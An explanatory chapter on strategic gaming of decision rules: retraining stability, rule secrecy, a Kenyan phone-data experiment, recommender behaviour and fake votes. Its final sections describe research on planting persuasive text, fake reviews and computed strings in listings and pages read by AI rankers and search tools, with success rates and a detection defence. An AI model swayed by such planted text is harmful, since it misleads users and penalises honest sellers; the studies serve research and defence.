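Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. The loss is the designer's measure of error. Its smoothness $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data can tilt the loss, and its convexity $\gamma$ is how steeply the loss curves upward around the best rule. Retraining settles on a single stable rule if

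$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the shop example, with squared error as the loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal and the sensitivity is $s$, so the condition is that $s$ is below 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also found that retraining may never settle if any of the three conditions fails. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0. A strict cutoff can cause similar jumps. In an example from Jagadeesan and colleagues, the cutoff keeps moving between 60 and 70.

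Retraining may still succeed when the condition is not met. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, says only that the guarantee disappears. Perdomo and colleagues simulated 18,357 loan applicants who could change three features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and never settled when they responded strongly. A more gradual form of retraining also settled when responses were weak, although none of the response strengths they tested met the condition under which they had proved it would settle.

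The theorem is harder to apply to large modern models. A neural network's loss is seldom convex in its parameters, and users react to the network's decisions, not its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead. The theorem also assumes that the same rule always leads to the same data, whenever the designer uses it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. That is doubtful for gaming, since a website owner who has built a link farm still has it after the rule changes back.

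### Forcing a rule to settle

A designer can make retraining settle by penalising large values, a common technique called regularization. Suppose the shop with $s = 1.2$ halves every new benchmark. The rule becomes $5 + 0.6\,b$, which settles at 12.5. But sellers facing a benchmark of 12.5 get 25 reviews on average, so the stable benchmark is half the average it is supposed to match. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that too much regularization can eliminate the meaningful solutions.

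They also examined whether a cleverer method could find a stable rule where plain retraining fails. With one number, a line of algebra finds it, though for $s = 1.2$ the result is a useless benchmark of −50. With many signals, they proved that the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, meaning a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows an efficient method for that. The problem can become this hard just past the point where retraining is no longer guaranteed to work, even with squared error and straight-line responses like those of the sellers.

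Like the earlier hardness results, this one concerns the worst case. Efficient methods also exist if the designer is only very slightly past that point and will accept an approximate answer. But a company whose rule keeps changing cannot assume that more computing power will find a stable one.

### A stable rule may not be the best one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. A different rule might still do better after people respond to it.

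Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same numbers also work for a bank. Suppose that, before the bank's forecasts have any effect, half of its borrowers have a 70 percent chance of repaying and the other half have a 30 percent chance. The bank offers better terms to people it rates highly, which makes them more likely to repay, and worse terms to the rest. Every 5 points a forecast is above or below 50 percent raises or lowers the true repayment rate by 1 point. The stable forecasts are therefore 75 and 25 percent, which match the repayment rates they produce.

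The bank can reduce its average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 by forecasting 83 and 17 percent instead. The true rates then become 77 and 23 percent, so both forecasts are wrong, but borrowers are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning. The new forecasts are best only by the bank's measure of error. Borrowers in the weaker group get worse terms and default more often.

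Perdomo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between a stable rule and the best rule, and the bound shrinks as people respond less to the rule in use.

### Using a signal less than the data recommend

In the bank example, the best forecasts were more extreme than the stable ones, but when people game a signal, the best rule is usually more cautious than the stable one. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) showed that a designer can make better decisions by committing to give such a signal less weight than the data seem to justify.

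For example, suppose a bank estimates applicants' reliability from a signal they can inflate, and they inflate it in proportion to the weight $w$ that the bank gives it. Some people are better at this than others, for reasons unrelated to reliability. (If everyone inflated by the same amount, the bank could just subtract it.) Suppose that at a weight of 1 the differences in inflation have twice the variance of the differences in reliability. As a share of the squared error from ignoring the signal altogether, the bank's error is

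$$(1-w)^2 + 2w^4$$

The first term is the information about reliability the bank doesn't use, and the second is the inflation it lets through. Retraining on the existing data, treated as fixed, gives a weight of $1/(1+2w^2)$.

| Weight in force | Weight that retraining recommends next | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 37.5% |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 200% |

Retraining eventually settles at a weight of about 0.59, but a weight of 0.5 gives a lower error. It is hard to stay at 0.5, because an analyst who examined the data collected at that weight would correctly report that 0.67 fits them better. Switching to 0.67 would reduce the error to 33 percent until applicants noticed, and then raise it to 51 percent.

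This argument requires that people game a signal more when it counts for more, and that the designer can resist using information it already has. A single bank among many has less reason to resist, because its restraint barely reduces what applicants gain from a better credit record. It gives up useful information and gets little in return.

The designer also has to know or learn how people will respond. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for a designer who knows neither people's original features nor what it costs to change them. The designer publishes a rule, observes the errors, adjusts the rule and repeats. Over time, the designer's average error approaches that of the best fixed rule, judged by how people would have responded to that rule. Ordinary retraining cannot make this comparison because it treats the existing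 data as fixed.

Dong and colleagues assume that only people who deserve rejection game the rule, and that the designer learns the right answer in every case. The second assumption is reasonable for a spam filter whose users report mistakes, but not for a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

### When faster retraining favours gamers

When a rule goes out of date because people adapt to it, designers can update it more often. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, found that this can backfire when many lenders and borrowers keep adapting to each other.

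In the basic model, lenders choose a moderate or a strict threshold. Reliable borrowers can leave their applications alone or pay 5 to strengthen them. Unreliable borrowers can fake their applications for 1 or pay 5 to become reliable. A loan is worth 50 to any borrower. The lender earns 20 if the borrower repays and loses 50 if not. Moderate lenders cannot detect faking and accept everyone, while strict lenders accept only reliable borrowers who have strengthened their applications. Strategies that have earned more than the average become more common.

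With 85 percent of borrowers reliable, the model always ends in one of two states:

| | Moderate lenders win | Strict lenders win |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable borrowers | Do nothing, get loans | Pay 5, get loans |
| Unreliable borrowers | Fake, get loans | Fake, get rejected |
| Lender's average return per applicant | 9.5 | 17 |
| Starting points that lead here, equal speeds | 30% | 70% |
| Starting points that lead here, lenders five times faster | 52% | 48% |

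Faster lenders therefore end up more often in the state where they earn less. Strengthening an application costs a tenth of what a loan is worth, so reliable borrowers stop doing it only when more than 90 percent of lenders are moderate. Lenders that change quickly can reach that level before most reliable borrowers have started strengthening their applications. After that, the fakers stay, because a lender that became strict would reject all the reliable borrowers, who have not strengthened their applications, and earn nothing.

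In this model, speed affects whether gaming works but does not cause it, since unreliable borrowers fake in both states. Reliable borrowers are also better off in the state that lenders dislike, because they save the 5.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that moderate lenders cannot detect faking. When Couto and colleagues let them detect all of it, 96 percent of starting points led to moderate lenders and honest improvement. In the model, "retraining" means copying a more profitable lender's threshold, which is much cruder than fitting a rule to data. The percentages count starting points in a simulation and do not estimate how often real lenders get into trouble.

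Couto and colleagues acknowledge a contrasting result in a 2021 paper by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, which found that a designer who updates faster than users do can reduce the risk for both. They suggest the results may differ because that paper modeled one designer, while theirs modeled many competing lenders. A monopoly search engine and a small bank might therefore need different advice about how often to retrain.

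### The price of opacity

Opacity, or keeping a decision rule secret from the people it is applied to, is seldom complete, as Google's 2024 leak showed. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Users therefore often have a rough idea of the secret rule and act on that idea.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the designer's error rate when users have to guess the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. A positive price means secrecy makes the designer's decisions less accurate.

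A small mistake by users can cause a large one for the designer. In the earlier cutoff example, applicants need 60 points to be qualified and will add up to 10 to get in. Suppose the designer sets the cutoff at 70 to allow for gaming but keeps it secret, and applicants believe it is 68. Those who start between 58 and 68 raise their scores to 68 and fail. Those between 68 and 70 think they are safe, do nothing and fail too. The designer therefore rejects every qualified person who started below 70, who make up 10 percent of all applicants.

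The result reverses if the designer has made no allowance for gaming and uses a cutoff of 60:

| What applicants believe | Errors if the cutoff is 70 | Errors if the cutoff is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The true cutoff | 0% | 10% |
| A cutoff 2 points too low | 10% | 0% |
| A cutoff 2 points too high | 2% | 8% |

In the second column, the people who lose their places by guessing too low are qualified, while in the third they are unqualified. In that case, secrecy helps the designer.

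Ghalme and colleagues proved that keeping a rule secret can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse, which explains both columns. The "price of opacity" is therefore the share of applicants who are qualified and lose their places because of the secrecy, minus the share who are unqualified and lose theirs.

Secrecy must therefore hurt the designer if it makes enough people lose their places. If a public rule gets 5 percent of decisions wrong, it can wrongly accept at most 5 percent of applicants. If secrecy makes more than 10 percent of applicants lose places they would have had under that rule, most of those people must be qualified.

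### A test on loan applications

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, an American lending site. They trained a classifier with Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which accounts for gaming by people who know the rule. They then simulated applicants who had to guess the rule from a sample of other people's applications and results.

When applicants saw only small samples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each applicant saw 4,096 examples, far more than a real applicant would see, secrecy still added about 4 points. Many of these well-informed applicants moved in the right direction but stopped just short of the cutoff.

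The Prosper data included social connections, so the researchers could also simulate people who learned only from their contacts. One applicant would have been approved if she had changed nothing. All but one of her contacts had been refused, which gave her such a distorted idea of the rule that she changed her application and was refused too. Another could easily have qualified but had too few contacts to realise it. Secrecy therefore favours people who know many other applicants, much as a high manipulation cost favours people with money.

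The researchers used real applications and connections but simulated the responses. They also treated Prosper's own risk scores as the correct answers, so a "qualified" applicant was one whom the site rated well, whether or not she would have repaid. The estimates of 9 and 4 points also depend on a designer who prepares for fully informed users and then keeps them uninformed. Ghalme and colleagues showed that a designer who could predict users' guesses could learn a rule suited to them, but secrecy makes those guesses hard to predict.

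### Users who know only the old rules

Colleges often publish last year's cutoff but not this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled applicants in this position. Each responds to a weighted average of past rules, in which every rule counts for a fraction $\gamma$ as much as the one that followed it. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with convexity.)

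They concluded that hiding the current rule can greatly increase the number of mistakes a designer makes while learning. In some worst cases the number grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. In others, it grows by a factor equal to the number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same one. A new rule takes time to dominate the average, so applicants keep responding to rules that the designer has already dropped.

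Retraining and secrecy make each other worse in this model, because applicants respond to the wrong rule when the designer changes it often and announces the changes late. If the designer published every new rule, applicants would respond to the right one. If it kept the same secret rule for years, the average of past rules would match the current rule, and secrecy would make no difference.

Shao and colleagues count the mistakes a college would make on a worst-case sequence of applicants, so a typical college would probably make far fewer. They also assume that applicants eventually learn the old rules exactly, which is true of published cutoffs but not of search rankings.

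### When hiding a rule helps

The case for secrecy is clearest with the lenient cutoff of 60, because most of the people who benefit from knowing the rule are unqualified. Ghalme and colleagues found in simulations that a designer who ignores gaming and hides the rule can do better than one who publishes the best possible rule. Secrecy may also suit a spam filter, since ordinary senders rarely study the filter and hiding its rule mainly hinders spammers. Secrecy also works better if people who don't know the rule give up instead of guessing.

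A designer can also disclose part of a rule. Shao and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to publish several possible rules, one of which is real. Suppose the college with a cutoff of 60 says only that the cutoff is 60 or 70, and applicants think each equally likely. Raising a score to 60 then has half the expected value, so unqualified people will add only 5 points instead of 10, and wrong acceptances fall from 10 to 5 percent. But some qualified people between 65 and 70 will raise their scores to 70 unnecessarily. The error rate and the average burden on qualified applicants are the same as if the college had published a cutoff of 65. The vague announcement also stops working once people notice that applicants with 61 always get in.

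Whether a company should publish its rule or keep it secret therefore depends on facts it can investigate. Openness works better if the rule already accounts for gaming and many qualified people need to know the rule to meet it. Secrecy works better if the rule is lenient and the people who would exploit it cannot learn it some other way. Researchers have measured how much disclosure weakens a rule in practice in a field experiment in Kenya.

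These models treat every change people make as gaming. This favours secrecy, because it leaves out the real improvements people could deliberately make if they knew the standard. In another version of Couto and colleagues' model, strict lenders tell rejected borrowers what would get them accepted, then accept those who really improve. From most starting points, all the unreliable borrowers become reliable, though reliable borrowers still have to pay to strengthen their applications. These lenders can safely explain their rule because they still catch anyone who uses the explanation to fake an application.

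## Experiments with people who face a rule

To model gaming, researchers need to know how hard it is for people to change their behavior and how well people know the rule. They usually have to assume both, but experiments can measure them. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, measured how readily they changed their behavior for money, and used the results to design a decision rule that accounts for gaming. They then paid participants to game the rule.

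### An app that paid people for looking rich

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that use an applicant's calls, texts and other phone activity to estimate whether the applicant will repay. Around the time of the experiment, about 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

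Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that estimated a trait such as income from people's phone use. They then paid people according to the estimate. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures, including calls, texts, battery level and location, but not the content of messages. Sending more texts does not make anyone richer, so any change people made to increase their payment was gaming.

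Each Wednesday, participants could accept a new "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. They had to accept before seeing the terms, so the terms could not affect who accepted. Unattractive terms could still discourage participants from uploading their data at the end of the week, and the researchers had to exclude anyone who did not upload it.

### Random offers reveal what each change costs

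In some weeks participants received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered a random amount for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Some offers deducted money instead. Because the offers were random, people with generous offers did not differ systematically from people with poor ones. If those with generous offers received more calls, the offer was the likely reason.

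The researchers assumed that each additional change is harder than the last. If someone changes a behavior by $\Delta$ actions, the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\Delta^2$, where a higher $c$ means that the behavior is harder to change. With a reward of $\beta$ cents per action, the person gains

$$\beta\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}c\Delta^2$$

This is largest when $\Delta = \beta/c$, which is the person's best response. The researchers could therefore work backwards from the changes people made to the value of $c$:

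| Behavior | Estimated $c$ | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easier to fake than calls, which cost more. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to fake than incoming ones, which need someone else's help. Complex patterns, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple totals. How well a behavior predicted a trait did not indicate how hard it was to fake. For example, average battery level was among the best predictors of the traits the researchers examined, but people could change it easily.

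Participants also differed in their ability to game the rule. Those at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9 percent easier on average than everyone else, so most of the difference came from something the survey did not measure.

The individual estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, raising the reward by a cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, but the standard error was 16. The evidence that people responded to the offers at all is much stronger because it combines many behaviors. Paying for one behavior could also change another. For example, people sent more texts when the app paid them for missed incoming calls, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The researchers left most of these side effects out of the model because they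 were too uncertain to estimate.

### A rule that allows for gaming

An ordinary regression looks for the weights that best fit people's normal behavior. With a single signal $x$ and a trait $y$, it chooses a constant $\alpha$ and a weight $\beta$ to minimise the average of

$$(y - \alpha - \beta x)^2$$

The "strategy-robust" estimator replaces normal behavior with the behavior it expects once people know the weight:

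$$\left(y - \alpha - \beta\left(x + \frac{g\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2$$

Here $g$ is a person's gaming ability, and 1 is a typical value. Gaming therefore adds $g\beta^2/c$ to their score. As in Frankel and Kartik's bank example, the harm comes from differences in ability, which make a skilled gamer look like someone with more of the trait. The designer doesn't know a new applicant's ability, so the estimator averages the error over the range of abilities estimated from the random offers.

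The added amount grows with the square of the weight and shrinks as $c$ rises. The estimator therefore tends to put less weight on behaviors that are easy to fake, as it did in the rule for income. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful signals. The researchers limited both kinds of rule to three signals each so participants could read them on a small screen.

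| Behavior | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Receiving a text | +0.065 | 0 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Making a call | +0.625 | +0.542 |

People with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. Under the standard rule, a typical participant who wanted to look rich would send about 11 fewer texts a week ($0.395/0.035$). The robust rule cuts the weight on sent texts to about a quarter of its previous value, which cuts the effect of faking them on the score to about a fourteenth. It barely changes the weight on calls, because calls are harder to fake.

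In the researchers' simulations, simply dropping every signal that is easy to fake worked less well than the robust rule, because even an easily faked signal carries some information. They also simulated repeated retraining, which came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than the rule had done before any retraining.

### How much accuracy disclosure cost

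In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it "guessed" that a participant had a certain trait, such as high income, being married or a good score on an intelligence test. The experiment randomly varied whether the standard or the robust rule set the payment, and whether the participant saw the rule. Participants who saw it received the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behavior would earn. The others knew only the trait and the maximum reward.

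The researchers measured how far each payment was from the amount the participant's true trait called for. The table shows the root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large mistakes, across all the traits:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants had to guess the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it would result in an error 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard rule. An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put this increase at about 8 percent, but it covered only three traits. The robust rule's error was about 11 percent higher when disclosed than when secret.

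Random assignment makes disclosure the most likely reason for these differences, though their size is uncertain. The standard errors are 5.9 percentage points for the 23 percent figure and 4.2 for the 9.3 percent figure, so the true loss from disclosing the robust rule could plausibly be from about 1 to 18 percent. The robust rule's advantage over the standard one, once participants knew both, is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.021$). For income alone, the difference could easily have arisen by chance ($p = 0.495$).

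The researchers' model of behavior predicted the robust rule's error much more accurately than the standard rule's. For the disclosed robust rule, it predicted an error of $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. For the disclosed standard rule, it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64, so people did much less damage to that rule than predicted.

The percentages also give little indication of how useful the rules were in the first place. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so ignoring the phone data and paying everyone the average amount would increase the error by only about 1 percent. A lender with a more informative signal would have more to lose from disclosure, but it would also have more reason to keep using the signal after people began to game it.

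### People who guessed often moved the wrong way

Participants who had to guess the rule did not generally do what it rewarded. The researchers estimated how each rewarded behavior changed, and 38.5 percent of these estimates went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4 percent for participants who saw the rule. Many of the estimates were too noisy to distinguish from no change, so this is weak evidence that people guess worse than chance, but it suggests that their guesses helped them little.

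In the income challenge, participants who had to guess what high earners do made about 5 fewer calls a week than usual and sent about 12 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes was statistically significant.

Secrecy protected both rules in Kenya, but Ghalme and colleagues found in their loan simulations that it could hurt a designer who had prepared for gaming. The form of the reward may explain the difference. The loan applicants had to pass a cutoff, whereas the Kenyan app paid a little more or less for each action, so a small mistake changed the payment only slightly.

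### What the Kenyan experiment leaves out

The rewards were modest but fairly realistic. The average payout in the disclosed challenges was just under $4, and a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time was $4.80. But a borrower who learns to game a lender may benefit for years, which justifies more effort than a reward that lasts a week.

Participants also had no time to develop a market for gaming services. The researchers partly made up for this by using focus groups to find the best ways to change each behavior and discussing such methods with participants when they joined. But they could not reproduce a business that sends thousands of fake texts for a fee. Such a business would make texts even easier to fake, so a designer using the old estimates would give them too much weight. The designer in the experiment also took no countermeasures, such as looking for suspicious accounts or changing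 the rule in response to gaming.

The choice of traits probably made the robust rule look better than it would on average. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the researchers favored traits for which the two rules differed, a criterion missing from their preregistered plan. They warn that these traits may be unusually sensitive to gaming. They also had to discard a week of data after a server failure.

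Few companies would pay thousands of customers to change their behavior just to measure costs. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the offers. Their predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. In simulations, a rule designed with cost estimates from the survey achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence. A survey may therefore be a useful start where an experiment is impractical, but it is not a reliable substitute.

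### Listeners who shape their recommendations

The Kenyan participants wanted money from the app. People who use a recommender system may instead change their behavior to get better recommendations later. For example, someone might skip a song he enjoys because he does not want to hear many similar ones. This fits the definition of gaming because he hides his real taste from the system to get a better result. However, he and the designer may both want recommendations he will like.

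In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people game recommendation systems. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants for an online laboratory experiment. Half expected personal recommendations at the end. The other half expected none, but knew that the researchers would use their behavior to study musical tastes.

Participants first listened as they normally would on a service such as Spotify. Before a second session, each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. One description said that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes", and another that it mainly used listening time. The researchers chose the songs, so participants' clicks could not change what played next. On a real service, clicks do affect later songs, which makes it hard to tell whether someone clicked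 differently because of the algorithm or because of the songs.

Participants who read that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that listening time mattered. Because both groups had received information, the ratio combines any extra clicking in the first group with any reduced clicking in the second. The description also affected how much listening time varied from song to song.

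Cen and colleagues conclude that a wish to please the researchers was not the main reason participants pressed the buttons. If it had been the only reason, the promise of recommendations should have made little difference, since both halves read the same descriptions. But the two halves behaved differently on almost every measure. A wish to please could still have contributed, because people who expected recommendations may also have paid more attention to the instructions.

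In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants reported deliberately influencing their recommendations on real platforms. Some said they used a browser's private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. People may misremember or exaggerate such habits, but the experiment shows that some listeners will adjust their clicks when they know what counts.

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) showed mathematically that such adjustments can help a platform in the short term but make its data a poor guide to what people would do under a different algorithm. This matters to a company that wants to train a new algorithm on old data. A "like" from a listener who believes that likes matter may mean something different from one from someone who doesn't.

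Participants received a clear description of the algorithm just before they used it, whereas most platforms explain little and change their systems without notice. The experiment lasted only two listening sessions, and the reward was a set of song recommendations. The results therefore show that people can respond to what they believe about an algorithm, but not how much of the clicking on Spotify or TikTok is strategic.

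### One false vote attracts real ones

A fake signal can also change what honest people do. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) on a social news website where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one fake upvote as soon as they appeared, one fake downvote, or, in most cases, neither.

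The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than to upvote an untouched comment. Comments given a fake upvote ended up with scores 25 percent higher on average. Fake downvotes attracted some more downvotes, but other users responded with upvotes, and the final scores were similar to those of untouched comments.

Ordinary voting records could not have shown this, because good comments tend to get both early and later votes even if nobody pays attention to the score. Here, the experimenters chose at random which comments got the first vote, so quality cannot explain the difference.

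The finding makes buying a review look more worthwhile, since the review may attract genuine praise as well as count towards the average. Deleting the fake review later may not undo its effect, because the honest opinions it influenced remain. But voting on a comment is free and has few consequences, and people may be more careful when rating something they paid for. The effect also varied by subject, appearing in discussions of politics, culture and business but not in those of economics or general news.

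Muchnik and colleagues placed only one vote on each comment and had the website's cooperation. A seller who wants the same result has to avoid detection, and competitors may be buying votes too. If every comment received a fake upvote, none would stand out, and the experiment did not measure how much of the advantage would remain.

### Students who compete for first place

For *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Nimrod Raifer and colleagues ran a ranking contest in which students wrote short documents for 31 search queries and competed for the top position over eight rounds. The students earned bonus points towards their course grade. After each round, they saw the ranking and their competitors' documents, then edited their own for the next round. They did not know the formula that ranked the documents.

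Many students copied from the winners, and losing documents tended to become more similar to the one that had just ranked first. Copying makes sense when the formula is secret, because the winning document is an example of what the formula rewards, even if the reason is unclear. Students could therefore game the ranking without working out the formula, which limits how much secrecy can protect a search engine that publishes its results.

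Copying a winning document differs from the behavior in Madmon and colleagues' model, in which publishers know how the search engine measures relevance and calculate how far to rewrite their pages. Copying can make documents more alike and spread features that did not help the winner succeed. It can also spread real improvements if the winning document explains the subject better.

Unlike a search company's penalty records, the contest data contain every version of every document, including edits that failed. But the contests were not a randomized comparison of ranking formulas, so they cannot show whether a different formula would have led to less copying. The students were also competing for only a few bonus points with short texts, and they could not buy links, take over old domains or hire consultants. The researchers did not penalise copying or change the formula to stop it.

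## Experiments that plant text in what AI systems read

Microsoft has found companies trying to plant preferences in AI assistants' memories, and since May 2026 Google's spam policy has explicitly covered manipulation of its AI answers. These facts don't show how often planted text changes an answer, so researchers have planted text themselves to find out.

Outsiders can get text into an AI system through the pages it retrieves or the data it is trained on. When someone asks a question, an AI search tool looks up web pages and passes some of their text to a model, which writes the answer. A planted page can affect answers within hours, but only while searches keep returning it. Text planted in the training data can affect answers even when the model doesn't look anything up, but it may take months to have any effect, and the person who planted it cannot easily tell whether the developer used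 it.

### The experiment that named GEO

*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, a November 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, introduced the term in its title. They collected 10,000 questions, gave a language model the top five Google results for each, and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages in various styles and measured how much of the new answer cited that page, giving more weight to text near the beginning. Adding quotations, statistics or references increased a page's visibility by up to about 40 percent, but keyword stuffing, the trick of the 1990s, did not help.

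The 40 percent gain is relative, so a page that supplied 10 percent of an answer would rise to about 14 percent. The rewritten page was always among the five that the model read, so the experiment could not show whether rewriting helps a search engine find a page. An answer also has limited space, so if the owners of all five pages add statistics, they cannot all gain.

A true and relevant statistic improves a page, but a model told to add statistics may invent them, and then the page only looks better supported.

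### Fifteen ways to move a product up a list

Shopping assistants can use a model to rank products from descriptions that the sellers wrote. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 ways of editing such descriptions. They used 729 items, mostly products, in lists of 7 to 10, and edited one description at a time. Models often favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers shuffled each list into ten orders and took the item's median rank. For a list of $L$ items, they measured the gain as

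$$\frac{\text{rank before} - \text{rank after}}{L-1}$$

An item that moves from last to first scores 1, and one that does not move scores 0. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.18 is about 1.6 places.

They also tested two filters. One asked another language model whether a description contained material meant to influence a ranking system, and the other searched for promotional phrases such as "top choice". Each wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the original descriptions. Expressed as places in a list of ten, the average gains on the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, were:

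| Edit | No filter | Model as filter | Phrase filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, sentences by Llama | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Trial and error, sentences by Qwen | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Strings computed from the ranker's parameters (StealthRank) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

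In the trial-and-error method, a model proposed sentences, checked how the ranker responded, and built on the ones that worked best. The computed strings gained least, although their makers had full access to the ranking model. The makers had optimised the strings for one set of ranking instructions, but the researchers tested them with another. Keeping those instructions secret may therefore defeat this attack, but not ordinary persuasive writing, which requires no knowledge of the system.

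Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and on GPT-4o mini no method produced a gain of more than about 0.9 places. Results also depend heavily on how researchers test. When Nimase and colleagues scored a set of StealthRank texts with their own procedure instead of StealthRank's, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05.

There is reason for caution about the highest success rates in the literature. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) appended arguments and imitation customer reviews to the last product in a list of ten. They reported that their best strategy moved the product to first place about 80 percent of the time, averaged over four commercial models. In a later test with GPT-4o mini by some of the same researchers, the arguments put an item first 33 percent of the time and the imitation reviews 56 percent.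 The later test used a different model and included web pages as well as products, and either change could explain the difference.

### Catching persuasive listings

That later test comes from *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences. In one example, the researchers took a listing for a car hose and added a first-person story in which a customer tries several brands and finds fault with named rivals. The hose moved from tenth place to first. Such a story would be hard to catch with a fact-checker or a filter for garbled text, because it is hard to disprove and fluently written.

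Yu and colleagues had a language model score each listing on five persuasive devices, such as piled-up endorsements, false urgency and attacks on competitors. Their system moves a listing to the bottom if it scores too high, and records the reason so that the seller can appeal. It detected 90 percent of the appended arguments and 96 percent of the imitation reviews, and flagged 1.2 percent of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three.

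On a smaller set of queries, the system pushed 0.6 percent of honest items out of the top three. Paraphrasing every listing before ranking pushed out 4 percent, and cutting every listing to 500 characters pushed out 4.5 percent. Those two methods also cannot identify the seller responsible.

Even a low error rate can harm many honest sellers if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 listings contain such an attack. The system would catch about 93 of them and flag about 1,200 honest listings, so roughly 13 honest sellers would be penalized for every manipulator caught.

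The detector also misses text that does not openly argue, catching only 2 to 3 percent of rewrites that added statistics or a confident tone, although these rarely improved an item's rank in this test. On web pages, it detected only half of the appended arguments. A simple length check did almost as well as the full system on the original attacks because they were unusually long. Shortening the attacks got them past the length check but made them much less effective. Most of the short attacks that still worked also got past the full system. Yu and colleagues report that TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses the system, so they have a commercial interest in it.

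### Demoting rewritten pages

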